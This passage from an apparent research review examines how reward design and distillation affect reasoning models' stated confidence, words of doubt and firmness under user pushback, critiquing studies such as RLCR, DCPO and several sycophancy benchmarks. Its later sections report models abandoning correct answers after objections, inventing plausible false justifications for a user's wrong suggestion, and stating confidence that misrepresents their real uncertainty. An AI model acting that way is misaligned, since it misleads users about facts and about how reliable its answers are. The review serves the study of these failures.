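The same reward would also penalize attempt inflation. A guess with a 3% chance of being right, stated at 75% confidence, would receive about −0.52 on average. Stated at 3%, it would receive just above zero, slightly more than declining would if the developer gave refusals no reward. The reward would therefore do little to discourage guessing, but it would strongly encourage the model to report low confidence when it guesses.

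Ma and colleagues tested RLCR on Qwen3-8B. The RLCR model's stated confidence had a lower expected calibration error than the GRPO model's (0.139 compared with 0.372) and a higher AUROC (0.753 compared with 0.532). Its average accuracy was 56.5%, compared with 57.4% for the GRPO model when it also had to state its confidence and 60.4% when it did not. The loss was larger on the 2024 AIME, where accuracy was 32.8% with RLCR and 40.0% with GRPO. RLCR also improved Llama-3.1-8B's calibration on a set of maths problems, but accuracy was 28.8%, compared with 36.3% with GRPO.

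In theory, training for calibration need not reduce accuracy, since the reward is highest for a model that picks the best answer and states its true chance of being correct. Ma and colleagues attribute the loss to a conflict between gradients, the directions in which training moves the parameters. If confident traces tend to be correct, training for accuracy makes them more common and so raises average confidence, while training for calibration lowers average confidence in an overconfident model. However, their proof treats the model's accuracy as a fixed target for confidence. Raising accuracy also narrows the gap between confidence and accuracy, and the conflict can disappear once the calculation includes this effect.

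The proposed remedy, DCPO, applies the accuracy reward only to the reasoning and answer, and a separate reward only to the tokens that state the confidence. It reached 60.8% accuracy with a calibration error of 0.128, compared with 57.3% and 0.258 without the separation. This is good evidence that separating the rewards helps, whatever the reason.

The confidence reward in DCPO can reward overstated confidence, though. It penalises the absolute distance between the stated confidence and a target, which is the average of the success rate across the group of attempts and the outcome of the attempt itself (1 if right, 0 if wrong). For a question with a 60% success rate, the target is 0.8 after a right answer and 0.3 after a wrong one. If the model can't distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones, the average penalty is 0.24 for stating 0.6 but only 0.20 for stating 0.8. Squaring the distance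 would make 0.6 the best choice.

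## What distillation does to expressions of doubt

A model can convey how sure it is in words as well as percentages. Reasoning traces are full of words such as "wait", "perhaps" and "maybe". These words may not match the uncertainty in the model's token probabilities or internal activations, though a reader will probably take them as signs that it is unsure. A student that imitates a teacher's traces learns the teacher's words of doubt, but its own uncertainty depends on how well it can solve the problem. Training can therefore change how much doubt the student expresses without changing how uncertain it is, or the reverse.

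### Faithful confidence expression

A model expresses its confidence faithfully when its wording agrees with its inner confidence. Gani, Meskin and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models*, measured this at each step of a trace. If D is the decisiveness of the wording and C is the inner confidence, both on a scale from 0 to 1, the faithfulness of a step is

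F = 1 − |D − C|

If a model's inner confidence is 0.6, a step worded with complete certainty (D = 1) scores 0.6, and a step with moderate hedging (D = 0.6) scores 1. To score a dataset, the team averaged over the steps of each trace and then over the range of confidence the model used, so that its most common confidence level would not dominate.

Unlike calibration, faithfulness doesn't depend on whether the answer is right. In the study, R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, which DeepSeek distilled from a later version of R1, answered 76% of a set of legal questions correctly, but only 6% of Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a collection of very hard expert questions. Its wording was about equally decisive on both (0.666 and 0.680), and its faithfulness scores were also similar (0.793 and 0.785). A model can therefore be faithful and almost always wrong, as long as its inner confidence is as misplaced as the confidence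 it expresses.

Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, rated decisiveness. Its ratings correlated at 0.88 with human ratings on short hedged statements, but at only 0.63 on longer passages. Under the rating instructions, "not enough information" counts as fully decisive and a direct question scores almost zero. An admission of ignorance can therefore raise a trace's decisiveness rating, while "Wait, is that correct?" probably lowers it even if the model then confirms the step.

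### Three estimates of inner confidence

Nobody can observe inner confidence directly, so Gani and colleagues estimated it in three ways:

- Token confidence is the concentration score from the previous section, here calculated from the five most likely next tokens. The team divided it by 8 and capped it at 1.
- Recurrent Confidence Chain (RCC) starts from the probabilities of the tokens that the model wrote. It uses hidden states, the model's internal activations, to link each step to the one before, and blends the result with the confidence of earlier steps.
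- Sampling consistency restarts the model ten times from the beginning of a step. A small model judges how many of the ten continuations agree with the original step.

The team describes RCC as based on hidden states, but it uses them only to choose which token probabilities to count. Two of the three estimates therefore use token probabilities. Hager and Mueller (2025) point out in *Uncertainty Distillation* that these depend on phrasing as much as on meaning.

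The scale of token confidence is also somewhat arbitrary. If the most likely token has a probability of 98% and the next four share the rest equally, the score is 0.53. If the top probability rises to 99.9%, the score is 0.83. The team chose the divisor of 8 to fit the range of scores in its early experiments, and a different divisor would have changed every gap between D and C. The change in a model's scores after training is therefore more informative than the size of the gap at any one time.

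### Instruct models that learned from R1's traces

To isolate the effect of reasoning training, Gani and colleagues compared two instruct models with versions that another team had fine-tuned on SYNTHETIC-1, a large set of maths and science traces written by R1. They tested the models on past AIME problems and SuperGPQA, a set of graduate-level questions. Each cell lists the instruct model's value first, then the fine-tuned model's.

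| Model and questions | Decisiveness | RCC | Token confidence | Faithfulness by RCC | Faithfulness by token confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, AIME | 0.793 → 0.634 | 0.882 → 0.881 | 0.775 → 0.842 | 0.819 → 0.694 | 0.781 → 0.664 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, SuperGPQA | 0.804 → 0.463 | 0.841 → 0.888 | 0.739 → 0.787 | 0.821 → 0.529 | 0.797 → 0.602 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, AIME | 0.974 → 0.750 | 0.943 → 0.927 | 0.964 → 0.874 | 0.914 → 0.783 | 0.900 → 0.767 |
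| Qwen2.5-7B, SuperGPQA | 0.959 → 0.584 | 0.911 → 0.925 | 0.909 → 0.822 | 0.884 → 0.642 | 0.854 → 0.682 |

The clearest case is Llama on SuperGPQA, where its wording became far less decisive while both estimates of its inner confidence rose. Gani and colleagues conclude that the training made the models sound more cautious without making them less confident inside. That fits Llama well but Qwen2.5 only partly, because Qwen2.5's token confidence fell by about 0.09 on both sets of questions. Some of its extra caution may therefore reflect real uncertainty, though its decisiveness fell by much more (0.22 and 0.38).

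The way the team extracted reasoning steps also weakens the comparison. It took them from between the thinking tags when a response had them, and otherwise from the whole response. The instruct models' steps therefore come from solutions of about 800 to 1,300 tokens, written for a user. The fine-tuned models wrote 7,000 to 10,000 tokens, most of it presumably working, which naturally contains more hesitation than a finished solution. The fine-tuned models' traces are less decisive, but this doesn't show that the models sound less sure when they answer the user.

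### The opposite result with Qwen3-8B

Gani and colleagues also compared R1-0528-Qwen3-8B with Alibaba's own Qwen3-8B and found differences in the opposite direction. Qwen3-8B had very high token confidence but much less decisive wording, so its faithfulness scores were only 0.546 on HLE and 0.586 on the legal questions. The model distilled from R1 used more decisive wording and had lower token confidence (0.726 on HLE and 0.674 on the legal questions). Because these two measures were close together, its faithfulness scores were higher, at 0.785 and 0.793.

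The team thinks distillation made the model sound more confident while lowering its inner confidence. But Qwen3-8B is itself distilled, and DeepSeek started from the Qwen3 base model that Qwen3-8B also descends from, not from Qwen3-8B itself.

Both patterns could come from the same process. Imitation pulls a student's writing style towards the teacher's, so whether the student seems to gain or lose doubt depends on the model used for comparison. A student of R1 looks hesitant beside Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which hardly hedges, but decisive beside Qwen3-8B, which hedges a great deal. In *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?*, Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026) counted words of doubt in maths traces and found more in Qwen3-8B's than in R1-Distill-Qwen-7B's, as expected if this explanation is right.

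The token confidence figures fit the explanation well. On SuperGPQA, the two instruct models were 0.17 apart before distillation and only 0.035 apart after it, at 0.787 and 0.822. R1-0528-Qwen3-8B was close to both, at 0.843. The decisiveness figures fit less well, because the same three models ended further apart, at 0.463, 0.584 and 0.741. They learned from different data and different versions of R1, which may explain the spread.

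Students don't simply copy their teacher's confidence, however. On HLE and SuperGPQA, the full R1 was more accurate than R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, yet its wording was less decisive and its token confidence lower. In theory, imitation leaves a student with more token entropy, and so less confidence, than its teacher, but the theory applies to text the teacher wrote, and here each model wrote its own. The full R1 tested may also be an earlier version than the one that taught the student. On SuperGPQA, the two had almost the same faithfulness (0.769 for R1 and 0.766 for the student), so the faithfulness score alone doesn't show their difference in confidence.

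### How far the estimates disagree

The estimate used can change which model looks more faithful. On average across five question sets, R1-0528-Qwen3-8B scored higher than QwQ-32B with RCC (0.771 against 0.734) and token confidence (0.784 against 0.759), but lower with sampling consistency (0.660 against 0.674).

The estimates of inner confidence also disagree about a single text. In one trace about a legal question, QwQ-32B wrote that it was uncertain and then reversed its reasoning before answering correctly. The trace's decisiveness was 0.565, while the model's inner confidence was 0.676 by token confidence, 0.726 by RCC and 0.880 by sampling consistency. The trace's faithfulness ranged from 0.870 down to 0.615, so it expressed the model's confidence fairly by one estimate and considerably understated it by another.

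Across all traces, decisiveness had a rank correlation of 0.63 with token confidence but only 0.10 with sampling consistency. Expressions of doubt therefore tend to appear in less predictable text, but they are barely related to whether the model would repeat the step. Sampling consistency can also give high confidence to short, incorrect reasoning. On one story puzzle, QwQ-32B gave a wrong answer in three steps and received the maximum confidence of 1.0, while R1-0528-Qwen3-8B reached the right answer in 147 steps and received 0.535.

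The comparison of instruct models with their fine-tuned versions reports only the two estimates built from token probabilities. It is still unknown whether the added doubt matches a greater tendency to change course on resampling, which would be closer to what "firmly held" means.

Asking models to hedge honestly is not an easy remedy. Liu (2025), in *MetaFaith*, improved the faithfulness of language models by up to 61% with prompts that tell a model to be aware of its own uncertainty. When Gani and colleagues gave similar prompts to reasoning models, faithfulness barely changed on average, though accuracy did change. On the AIME problems, the strongest prompt raised R1-0528-Qwen3-8B's accuracy from 63% to 77%, while its faithfulness, measured by RCC, fell from 0.788 to 0.780.

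### Self-distillation removes doubt that the teacher doesn't need

Training an instruct model on R1's traces makes it use more words of doubt. Self-distillation can reduce their use, because a teacher with the solution in its prompt expresses little doubt.

Kim and colleagues measured the effect with R1-Distill-Qwen-7B on 100 maths problems that the model solved in one to four of eight attempts. They varied what the prompt contained besides the problem and counted uses of ten markers of doubt, including "wait", "hmm", "maybe", "alternatively" and "check". The last column is calculated from the two before it.

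| Added to the prompt | Accuracy | Tokens per answer | Doubt markers per answer | Markers per 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.30 | 13,054 | 182.5 | 14.0 |
| A correct solution without its reasoning trace | 0.78 | 12,036 | 159.8 | 13.3 |
| An answer the model wrote after seeing the full solution | 0.95 | 2,808 | 24.1 | 8.6 |
| The full solution, trace included | 0.98 | 1,873 | 8.8 | 4.7 |

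The teacher's confidence is justified because it is right 98% of the time when it can see the full solution. A student that copies the teacher's confident tone does not have the solution, so its confidence lacks the same justification.

To test whether this matters, the team fine-tuned the model on 800 correct answers written without help, and separately on 800 correct answers written with the full solution in the prompt. Both sets would have passed a filter for correct answers. Training on the unaided answers left accuracy on the 2024 AIME roughly unchanged (54.79% before, 51.04% after), while training on the aided ones cut it to 20.21%. On the easier MATH-500, accuracy fell from 92.19% to 90.93% with the unaided answers and to 65.52% with the aided ones.

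On-policy self-distillation, in which the student writes the traces, did similar damage. It lowered accuracy on the 2024 AIME by about 41% of its starting value in R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, 46% in Qwen3-1.7B and 12% in Qwen3-8B. At words of doubt, the divergence between the teacher's and student's next-token probabilities was 1.9 to 6.8 times the average, and it was largest at "Hmm". Training therefore pushed the student especially hard away from expressing doubt.

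After self-distillation, R1-Distill-Qwen-7B showed less doubt in both its words and its token probabilities, while its accuracy dropped. Its average token entropy fell from 0.378 to 0.248. GRPO raised entropy slightly, from 0.378 to 0.401, perhaps because the team allowed larger increases in token probability than the usual 20%. A faithfulness score could stay high after self-distillation despite the drop in accuracy, because the model's confident words would match its confident probabilities.

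One of the team's examples illustrates what was lost. The problem is to count the ways to fill a grid with six digits so that its rows and columns meet certain sums. The self-distilled model correctly worked out that the top three digits must add up to 8, but then ignored that condition, counted ten choices for each column, and answered 1,000. It did check its result against the example in the problem, which fitted. The GRPO-trained model kept questioning its constraints and reached the correct answer, 45.

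Self-distillation is not always harmful in this way. In chemistry, it shortened answers and improved scores faster than GRPO did. Kim and colleagues attribute the difference to the range of problems, because the chemistry set has six types of question and the test uses the same types. In their own experiments on up to 512 maths problems, models trained by self-distillation learned quickly when there were 128 problems or fewer, but those trained on the fewest problems did worst on unfamiliar tests. Models seem not to need expressions of doubt on problems they have effectively seen before.

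### Lost doubt or lost length?

The aided answers contained less doubt, but they were also much shorter, and their length alone could explain the harm. With the full solution in the prompt, the number of doubt markers fell by a factor of about 21. The text was seven times shorter and had a third as many markers per token, so length accounts for most of the fall. Whatever its tone, a model that learns to finish in 2,000 tokens will struggle with problems that used to take it 12,000.

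Kim and colleagues tried to isolate the effect of doubt by penalising the ten markers during reinforcement learning. Training made a marker less probable wherever the model wrote it, even in attempts that reached the right answer. This hurt performance compared with ordinary GRPO, but less than self-distillation did. The team presents this as causal evidence that suppressing doubt contributes to the decline. It is good evidence that removing those words does damage, but the answers also became shorter. Words like "check" and "alternatively" also introduce actual checks and other methods, so the penalty discouraged useful work as well as expressions of doubt.

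Another of their experiments supports the length explanation. The team told the informed teacher to write out every step and express as much uncertainty as possible. Its answers then averaged 31.4 markers in 3,098 tokens, or about 10 per 1,000. That is more than twice its earlier rate and not far below the 14 per 1,000 of an unaided answer. Training with this teacher still substantially reduced accuracy. If the rate of doubt were what mattered, most of the harm should have disappeared.

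Yet length isn't the whole explanation either. When the team limited answers to 4,096 tokens during training, GRPO still did better than self-distillation on both maths tests. GRPO's answers could run up to that limit while self-distillation kept its answers short, so the two weren't compared at equal length. But the result shows that models can learn to use a small token budget much better than self-distillation teaches them to.

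In a companion study, *Understanding Reasoning in LLMs through Strategic Information Allocation under Uncertainty*, Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of adding expressions of doubt. They took failed maths attempts by two Qwen3 base models, cut them off at various points, inserted a sentence such as "Wait, is that correct?" and let the model continue. About 15% of the attempts then reached the right answer. Without the inserted sentence, almost none recovered when the cut came 90% of the way through. So a few words that contain no information about the error can start a successful correction.

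That experiment used only failed attempts, where a change of course can only help. The same sentence might also lead a model to abandon a right answer, and the companion study gives some reason for concern. It examined corrections that began with doubt alone, before any visible error, and used GPT-5 to judge whether the reasoning had actually gone wrong. GPT-5 found errors in 37% of cases for R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, 24% for R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, 21% for Qwen3-8B and 16% for Qwen3-14B, so most of the spontaneous doubts were about sound reasoning. These rates don't show whether doubt is better than chance at finding errors, because that depends on how often each model's reasoning is wrong. A stronger model has fewer errors to find, which may be why the larger models have lower rates.

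Distillation seems to add spontaneous doubt. Kim and colleagues counted maths attempts in which a model went wrong, corrected itself and finished with the right answer. They found 44 for Qwen2.5-Math-7B and 731 for R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which DeepSeek trained from it. The correction began with doubt, without a visible error, in 9 of the 44 and 256 of the 731. They also report that 800 training examples are enough to instil or suppress the habit.

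The evidence as a whole suggests that doubt and length are compatible explanations. Words of doubt lead to checks and second attempts, which make a trace longer, and it is probably the checks that improve the answer. A test that separated doubt from length would remove the hesitant phrases from long traces while keeping every check, then train one model on the edited traces and one on the originals. The trace-editing experiment by Yoon and colleagues comes close, and the loss of calibration they found suggests that the removed text carried information about how likely the answer was to be right. But that experiment involved no training, and the editing removed the checks along with the hesitant phrases.

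### Distilling hidden states into stated confidence

If a model's activations indicate how likely it is to be right better than its words do, training can try to transfer that information into the words. Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, explain why this doesn't happen by itself. In three open models, they found one direction in the activations that corresponds to calibration and another that corresponds to stated confidence. The two directions were at right angles, so a change along one doesn't affect the other.

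*From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) describes a form of self-distillation that connects a model's hidden states to the confidence it states. Three copies of Qwen3-14B learned to state a confidence for their answers, each from a different target. The first copy's target was a probability that a probe had computed from the original model's hidden states, the second's was how often the model's sampled answers agreed, and the third's was the confidence that the original model had stated. The copies had the same starting point and the same procedure for sampling and filtering answers, so this is a matched comparison of the targets.

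Each copy took on the pattern of its target, including on questions outside the training domain. On EntityQ, one such set, the probe's probability rose from 0.013 in the tenth of cases it ranked lowest to 0.897 in the highest tenth. The copy trained on the probe followed this rise closely. The copy trained on stated confidence averaged 0.632 in the lowest tenth and 0.958 in the highest. That is a rise of 0.33, so the paper's description of it as nearly flat is slightly too strong, but a stated confidence of 63% where the probe gives about 1% hardly conveys how difficult the question is.

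Distillation can make a model's stated confidence more informative or preserve its faults, depending on what the student is trained to imitate. A student trained on the probe's probabilities also learns the probe's mistakes. This method trains the confidence the model reports, which may not necessarily change how often the model writes "wait" while reasoning, or whether it starts to hedge only after a user objects.

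## Holding an answer when a user pushes back

Few studies compare how a distilled model and an undistilled counterpart respond when a user objects to their answers. Most evidence on distilled models comes from related tests, in which researchers insert misleading text into a model's reasoning trace or word a question to invite a mistake. The pushback studies mostly cover reasoning models in general, which differ from their comparison models in far more than distillation.

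### Misleading text inside the trace

Li and Goyal (2026), in *Off-Trajectory Reasoning*, tested 15 open-weight models, most of them distilled. They took questions that a model could answer correctly by itself and cut its trace off at one of five points, from the start to 80% of the way through. There they inserted part of a trace that the same model had written for an unrelated question, and let the model continue. If the model follows the inserted text, it answers the wrong question. The recovery rate is the share of runs that still reach the right answer.

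On questions that all 15 models normally solved in all eight attempts, the average recovery rate was 74.9% in maths and 59.1% in programming. The table shows selected results in per cent.

| Model | Reasoning training | Maths | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | Distilled from R1 | 60.6 | 40.6 |
| DeepScaleR-1.5B | The model above, then reinforcement learning | 82.4 | 65.1 |
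| DeepMath-1.5B | R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, then reinforcement learning | 88.0 | 74.6 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | Distilled from R1 | 69.8 | 40.7 |
| QwQ-32B | Reinforcement learning | 79.7 | 47.9 |
| OpenThinker3-7B | Distilled from QwQ-32B | 85.6 | 74.9 |
| Qwen3-32B | Mainly reinforcement learning | 71.8 | 46.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | Distilled from larger Qwen3 models | 85.9 | 67.6 |
| AM-Thinking-32B | Distilled, then reinforcement learning | 33.4 | 43.0 |
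| LIMO-32B | Fine-tuned on 817 examples | 29.3 | none reported |

R1-Distill-Qwen-32B recovers less often than QwQ-32B, by 10 points in maths and 7 in programming, although both come from Qwen2.5-32B. But distilled models don't always recover poorly. OpenThinker3-7B recovers more often than its teacher, QwQ-32B, and Qwen3-8B recovers more often than Qwen3-32B. Skill at maths doesn't predict recovery either, since AM-Thinking-32B had the best maths scores of all 15 models.

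Much of the failure occurs because the model loses track of the question. The inserted text reduced recovery most at the start of the trace, before the model had restated the problem. When Li and Goyal left the first paragraph of the original trace in place, recovery rose above 83.5% in every model except LIMO-32B and AM-Thinking-32B. A low score for an R1-distilled model is therefore weak evidence about how firmly it would hold a conclusion it had already reached.

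Li and Goyal also tested whether models could build on a stronger model's reasoning. They chose questions that a model had solved at most once in eight attempts and started its trace with the opening of a stronger model's trace. No model solved more than 9.2% of the maths questions common to all the models tested. Models solved an average of 26.7% of the questions in their own hard sets, but 18.6% of the inserted openings already contained the right answer, which models often rejected. So although inserted text can distract a model from a question it can solve, inserting sound reasoning seldom helps it solve questions it otherwise can't.

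### A weakness that passes from teacher to student

To find out what causes poor recovery, Li and Goyal fine-tuned small Qwen2.5 models (1.5B and 3B) on correct maths traces from AM-Thinking-32B, QwQ-32B or Qwen3-32B. The students scored similarly on MATH-500, but after 300 training steps, those trained on AM-Thinking's traces recovered significantly less often than the others, matching their teacher's weakness. Because all the traces ended in correct answers, Li and Goyal conclude that the weakness comes from the teacher's style of reasoning. Filtering for correct answers, as DeepSeek did for R1's students, would not remove it.

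Reinforcement learning with GRPO raised the recovery of AM-Thinking's students by 15 to 29 points and their accuracy by only 5 to 8, which closed the gap with the other students. Li and Goyal suggest that imitation shows a model only successful reasoning, whereas reinforcement learning also exposes it to failed attempts and rewards it for recovering from them. The two RL-trained versions of R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B in the table fit this explanation, but AM-Thinking-32B doesn't, because it went through reinforcement learning after distillation and still recovers only a third of the time in maths.

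These experiments isolate the effects of teacher choice and of reinforcement learning after distillation. Every student model was distilled, so the experiments can't show whether distillation makes a model easier to distract. Inserted text also differs from a user's objection because it appears as part of the model's own thinking.

A small test in *The Last Word Often Wins* (2026) shows how easily that difference can mislead. Models read worked solutions to school maths problems in which the stated answer was wrong and contradicted the reasoning. R1-Distill-Qwen-7B gave the wrong answer in 98 of 100 cases, compared with 59 for the instruct version of Qwen2.5-7B. Most of this gap may come from the instruction training that the distilled model never had, rather than from distillation, because the Qwen2.5-7B base model, which had neither, followed the wrong answer 90 times. The distilled model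 also got only 1% of the problems right when it had to answer from the question alone, so the same format problem left it with almost no correct answers of its own to hold.

### Matched pairs on questions that invite a mistake

Liu and Sreedhar's *Static Unit-Scale Bias Steering Transfers Poorly to a Reasoning-Distilled LLM* compares related models on 470 questions designed to trigger 11 kinds of cognitive bias. One is the conjunction fallacy, in which people judge two things together to be more probable than one of them alone. The lure rate is the share of answers that show the bias.

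Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct chose the lure answer on 33.2% of the questions and R1-Distill-Llama-8B on 25.5%, though the distilled model remained highly vulnerable to the conjunction fallacy and base-rate neglect. The gap was much larger in the OLMo-3 family, which has an instruct model and a reasoning model, Think, trained from the same base. At 32B, the rate was 19.6% for Instruct and 0.4% for Think. A low lure rate doesn't mean the answers are right, since a model can make other errors.

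Liu and Sreedhar also tried to steer the models towards or away from the lure by adding a fixed direction to their internal activations. This moved Llama's lure rate between 31% and 69% on the three most vulnerable kinds of question, but moved R1-Distill-Llama-8B's by only about 5 points, with no steady trend. The distilled model may hold its answers more firmly, or the direction may just matter less once the model writes a long trace. These tests measure resistance to a misleading question, not whether a model keeps its answer when a user disagrees.

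The lack of pushback tests is easy to miss because matched audits of other behaviour exist. In *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?*, Kini, Reddy and colleagues (2026) compared reasoning models with matched instruct models on safety, toxicity, stereotyping, ethics, privacy and questions about recent events, but not on pushback. They found that reasoning training often made behaviour worse. *Sycophantic Anchors* (2026) tested R1-Distill-Llama-8B with wrong suggestions from a user. It identified the sentences in the reasoning trace that contributed most to a wrong answer, and classed 41% of them as plausible but false justifications and 22% as treating the suggestion like a fixed requirement. The study describes how a distilled model comes to adopt a user's wrong suggestion, but it can't show that distillation is responsible because it didn't include an undistilled model for comparison.

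### Two routes from one OLMo-3 base

*The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (Huang and Cai, 2026) has the closest thing to a matched pushback test. It tracks sycophancy, the tendency to accommodate a user's opinion without good reason, through 741 saved versions of open models, including both routes from the OLMo-3 7B base.

They showed each model a short moral account and wrote the assistant's first verdict themselves, once as "wrong" and once as "acceptable". The user then stated the opposite opinion or made a neutral remark, and the model gave a second verdict. Capitulation is the difference

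flip rate after the opposing opinion − flip rate after the neutral remark

The neutral remark serves as the baseline. At one early point in OLMo-3's training, it produced flips 46% of the time.

For the OLMo-3 7B base, capitulation was 0.54. Training along the Instruct route lowered it and training along the Think route raised it, each by about 0.15 or less. The increase may not mean that learning to reason made the model easier to persuade. Huang and Cai measured the second verdict without letting the model reason first, so the Think model had to answer in a way it rarely does in use. The OLMo-3 developers also start the Instruct route from a version already fine-tuned for Think, so both models share that fine-tuning stage and the difference between them must come from later stages.

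The type of question also matters. On factual claims, the Instruct route raised capitulation from 0.39 to 0.50. The two models don't give way on the same questions, so models with the same flip rate can have quite different weaknesses. An earlier version from the same route predicted each model's pattern well, while the model from the other route predicted very little of it.

Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, found that the model in the Instruct route became more likely to give in to pushback after direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model to favour one response over another. They asked factual questions that every model in the study answered correctly, then followed up with 11 kinds of challenge, such as "That's wrong! Acknowledge the mistake". The model abandoned its right answer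 12% of the time after supervised fine-tuning and 32% of the time after DPO. The final stage, RLVR, left the rate about the same.

The preference data contained no clear examples of giving way to a user, and only 4% of it was multi-turn conversations. The effect came from the models that had written the responses. In the half of the data that mattered most, Qwen3-32B wrote the preferred responses and Qwen3-0.6B wrote the rejected ones. Qwen3-32B gives way to users 22.5 times as often as Qwen3-0.6B. When Blank and colleagues trained the student on that half alone, it gave way 35% of the time, compared with 0.6% when they swapped the preferred and rejected labels.

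They also fine-tuned the model to imitate the preferred responses, without using the rejected ones. This increased how often the model gave way by less than half as much as DPO did. So a student can acquire a teacher's tendency to yield from text unrelated to pushback, but imitation transfers it more weakly than preference training does. This makes R1's students hard to predict, because their response to disputes may have changed even though their training data contains almost none.

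### Nine reasoning models and one baseline

In *Consistency of Large Reasoning Models Under Multi-Turn Attacks*, Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026) ran the largest test covered here of reasoning models under sustained pushback. They gave nine models 700 multiple-choice questions. Whenever a model's first answer was right, they followed up with eight challenges in random order, including "Are you sure?", an appeal to majority opinion and a specific wrong answer offered as a suggestion.

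Eight of the nine models were more consistent than GPT-4o, the baseline. The differences were small to moderate, from 0.12 to 0.40 standard deviations across questions (d). The reasoning models differed far more from one another. GPT-OSS changed its answer at least once on 30 of 621 questions (5%), DeepSeek-R1 on 260 of 643 (40%) and Claude 4.5 on 347 of 664 (52%).

R1 counts among the eight more consistent models because the study's consistency score gives more weight to earlier rounds. A correct answer in round i, counting from zero, has a weight of γⁱ, with γ below one half, so each round outweighs all the later ones combined. With γ = 0.4, a model that is right only in the first of eight rounds scores 1.00, while one that is wrong only in the first scores 0.67. By plain average accuracy across the rounds, R1 was slightly below GPT-4o (89.9% against 91.3%).

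Li, Krishnan and Padman compare nine reasoning models with a single baseline, GPT-4o, which isn't enough to support their conclusion that reasoning gives meaningful but incomplete protection. Most of the nine were built from a different starting model than GPT-4o, and all of them differ from it in training data and preference training as well as in reasoning. GPT-4o also answered fewer questions correctly at the start, so it was tested on a different and probably easier set of answers. Flip rates among the reasoning models ranged from 5% to 52%, so a different baseline could have reversed the conclusion.

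Accuracy under challenge often exceeds initial accuracy, which they also interpret as a sign that models use the extra rounds to correct errors. But the challenges began only after a right answer, so accuracy under challenge starts from 100%, and the comparison can't show whether models correct errors.

The study reports that confidence barely predicted correctness, with a correlation of 0.07 and an AUROC of 0.57. The sample has 579 answers, almost exactly the number that GPT-5.1 first got right, so the result probably describes one model. The confidence measure is also insensitive, because it averages the log-probabilities of all the tokens in "The correct answer: X", and only the last depends on the question. If the model gives X a probability of 50% and the other four tokens are certain, the confidence comes out at 87%. The formula would therefore produce scores between 75% and 100% even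 for a model that was quite uncertain.

Low-confidence answers flipped somewhat more often, with 9.3% changing in the lowest third by confidence and 6.2% in the highest. Li, Krishnan and Padman then wrote confidence scores into the conversation to steady the model, and found that random scores worked better than measured ones. GPT-5.1 averaged 98.88% with random scores and 98.50% without scores, but this difference is no larger than the variation between runs, since the same model averaged 98.92% without scores in the main experiment.

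### R1 and DeepSeek-V3 in longer disputes

R1 looks firmer on SYCON, a benchmark that Hong, Byun and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Measuring Sycophancy of Language Models in Multi-turn Dialogues*. Its 500 conversations last five turns each and use free text instead of multiple choice. The score is the average number of turns before the model gives way, so a higher score means a firmer model.

| Model | Defending a debate position | Challenging stereotypes | Correcting false assumptions |
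|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 4.16 | 1.99 | 2.88 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 4.85 | 2.72 | 3.21 |
| GPT-4o | 4.67 | 1.23 | 2.92 |
| o3-mini | 4.97 | 2.31 | 2.98 |

R1 holds its answers longer than DeepSeek-V3 in all three settings. The two models share a base model, so this is a better comparison than R1 with GPT-4o, but it doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning because DeepSeek used different fine-tuning data and preference training for each.

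A high debate score may show that a model follows instructions well rather than that it holds its conclusions firmly, because the instructions assign it a position and the user repeats that they disagree without giving a reason. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, which has no reasoning training, scored 4.90, while its 7B version scored 0.83, so size mattered far more than reasoning in these scores. GPT-4o judged all the responses, including its own, and the stability of such judges is a separate problem.

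Hong and colleagues also compared base and instruct models in the debate setting. When the model had taken the assigned side in the first turn, the base version of Qwen2.5-7B kept to it in the second turn 71% of the time, and the instruct version 15%. For Llama-3.1-8B, the figures were 94% and 45%. The larger pairs differed much less. So a small distilled model that looks firmer than its instruct counterpart may do so because it skipped assistant training.

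### Which kinds of pushback work

An answer changes when the pressure exceeds the lead that the answer had. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, measured the two separately in 13 models, none of them reasoning models. The lead is

log p(own answer) − log p(suggested answer)

and the push is the amount by which a suggestion reduces it. If a model gives B 90% and C 5%, B's lead is log 18 ≈ 2.9. If another model gives B 99% and C 0.5%, the lead is about 5.3. A suggestion of C with a push of 4 changes the first model's answer and leaves the second's in place, although it moved both equally.

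In Yao and colleagues' models, the push from a user's objection varied by at most a factor of two or three between loosely and firmly held answers, while the answer's lead over the alternatives grew several-fold. Any training that concentrates a model's answers, as RLVR often does, can therefore lower its flip rate without reducing the influence of pushback. A larger lead also makes wrong answers harder to correct.

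This applies when the suggestion comes with the question. Saying "I think the answer is X" was much more effective after the model had answered. Instruct models and other post-trained versions then adopted the wrong answer on 61% to 100% of questions they had got right, compared with 12% to 52% when the same sentence came with the question. Most gave up firmly held answers nearly as readily as loosely held ones, but Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct gave up nearly all of its least firmly held answers and only about a quarter of its firmest.

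Plain doubt had a weaker effect. When the user replied "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", base models mostly kept their answers, while post-trained models abandoned between 6% and 52% of their firmest answers. In the Tülu 3 family, the model changed its answer most often right after supervised fine-tuning, before any preference training, so preference training isn't the only cause.

Reasoning models show a similar pattern, though less clearly. Li, Krishnan and Padman report that suggesting a specific wrong answer produced the highest or second-highest flip rate in every model, while claiming expertise was least effective. Their failure counts are less one-sided, with 155 failures across the nine models from the suggestion and 169 from each of the two plainest challenges. Claude 4.5 was especially sensitive to the claim that most people disagree, and Grok-4.1 to the suggested answer,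 which caused 44 of its 101 failures. *Talked Out of the Truth* (2026) tested five kinds of pressure on models that also take images, and found that plainly stating the wrong answer was the most effective and displaying conviction the least.

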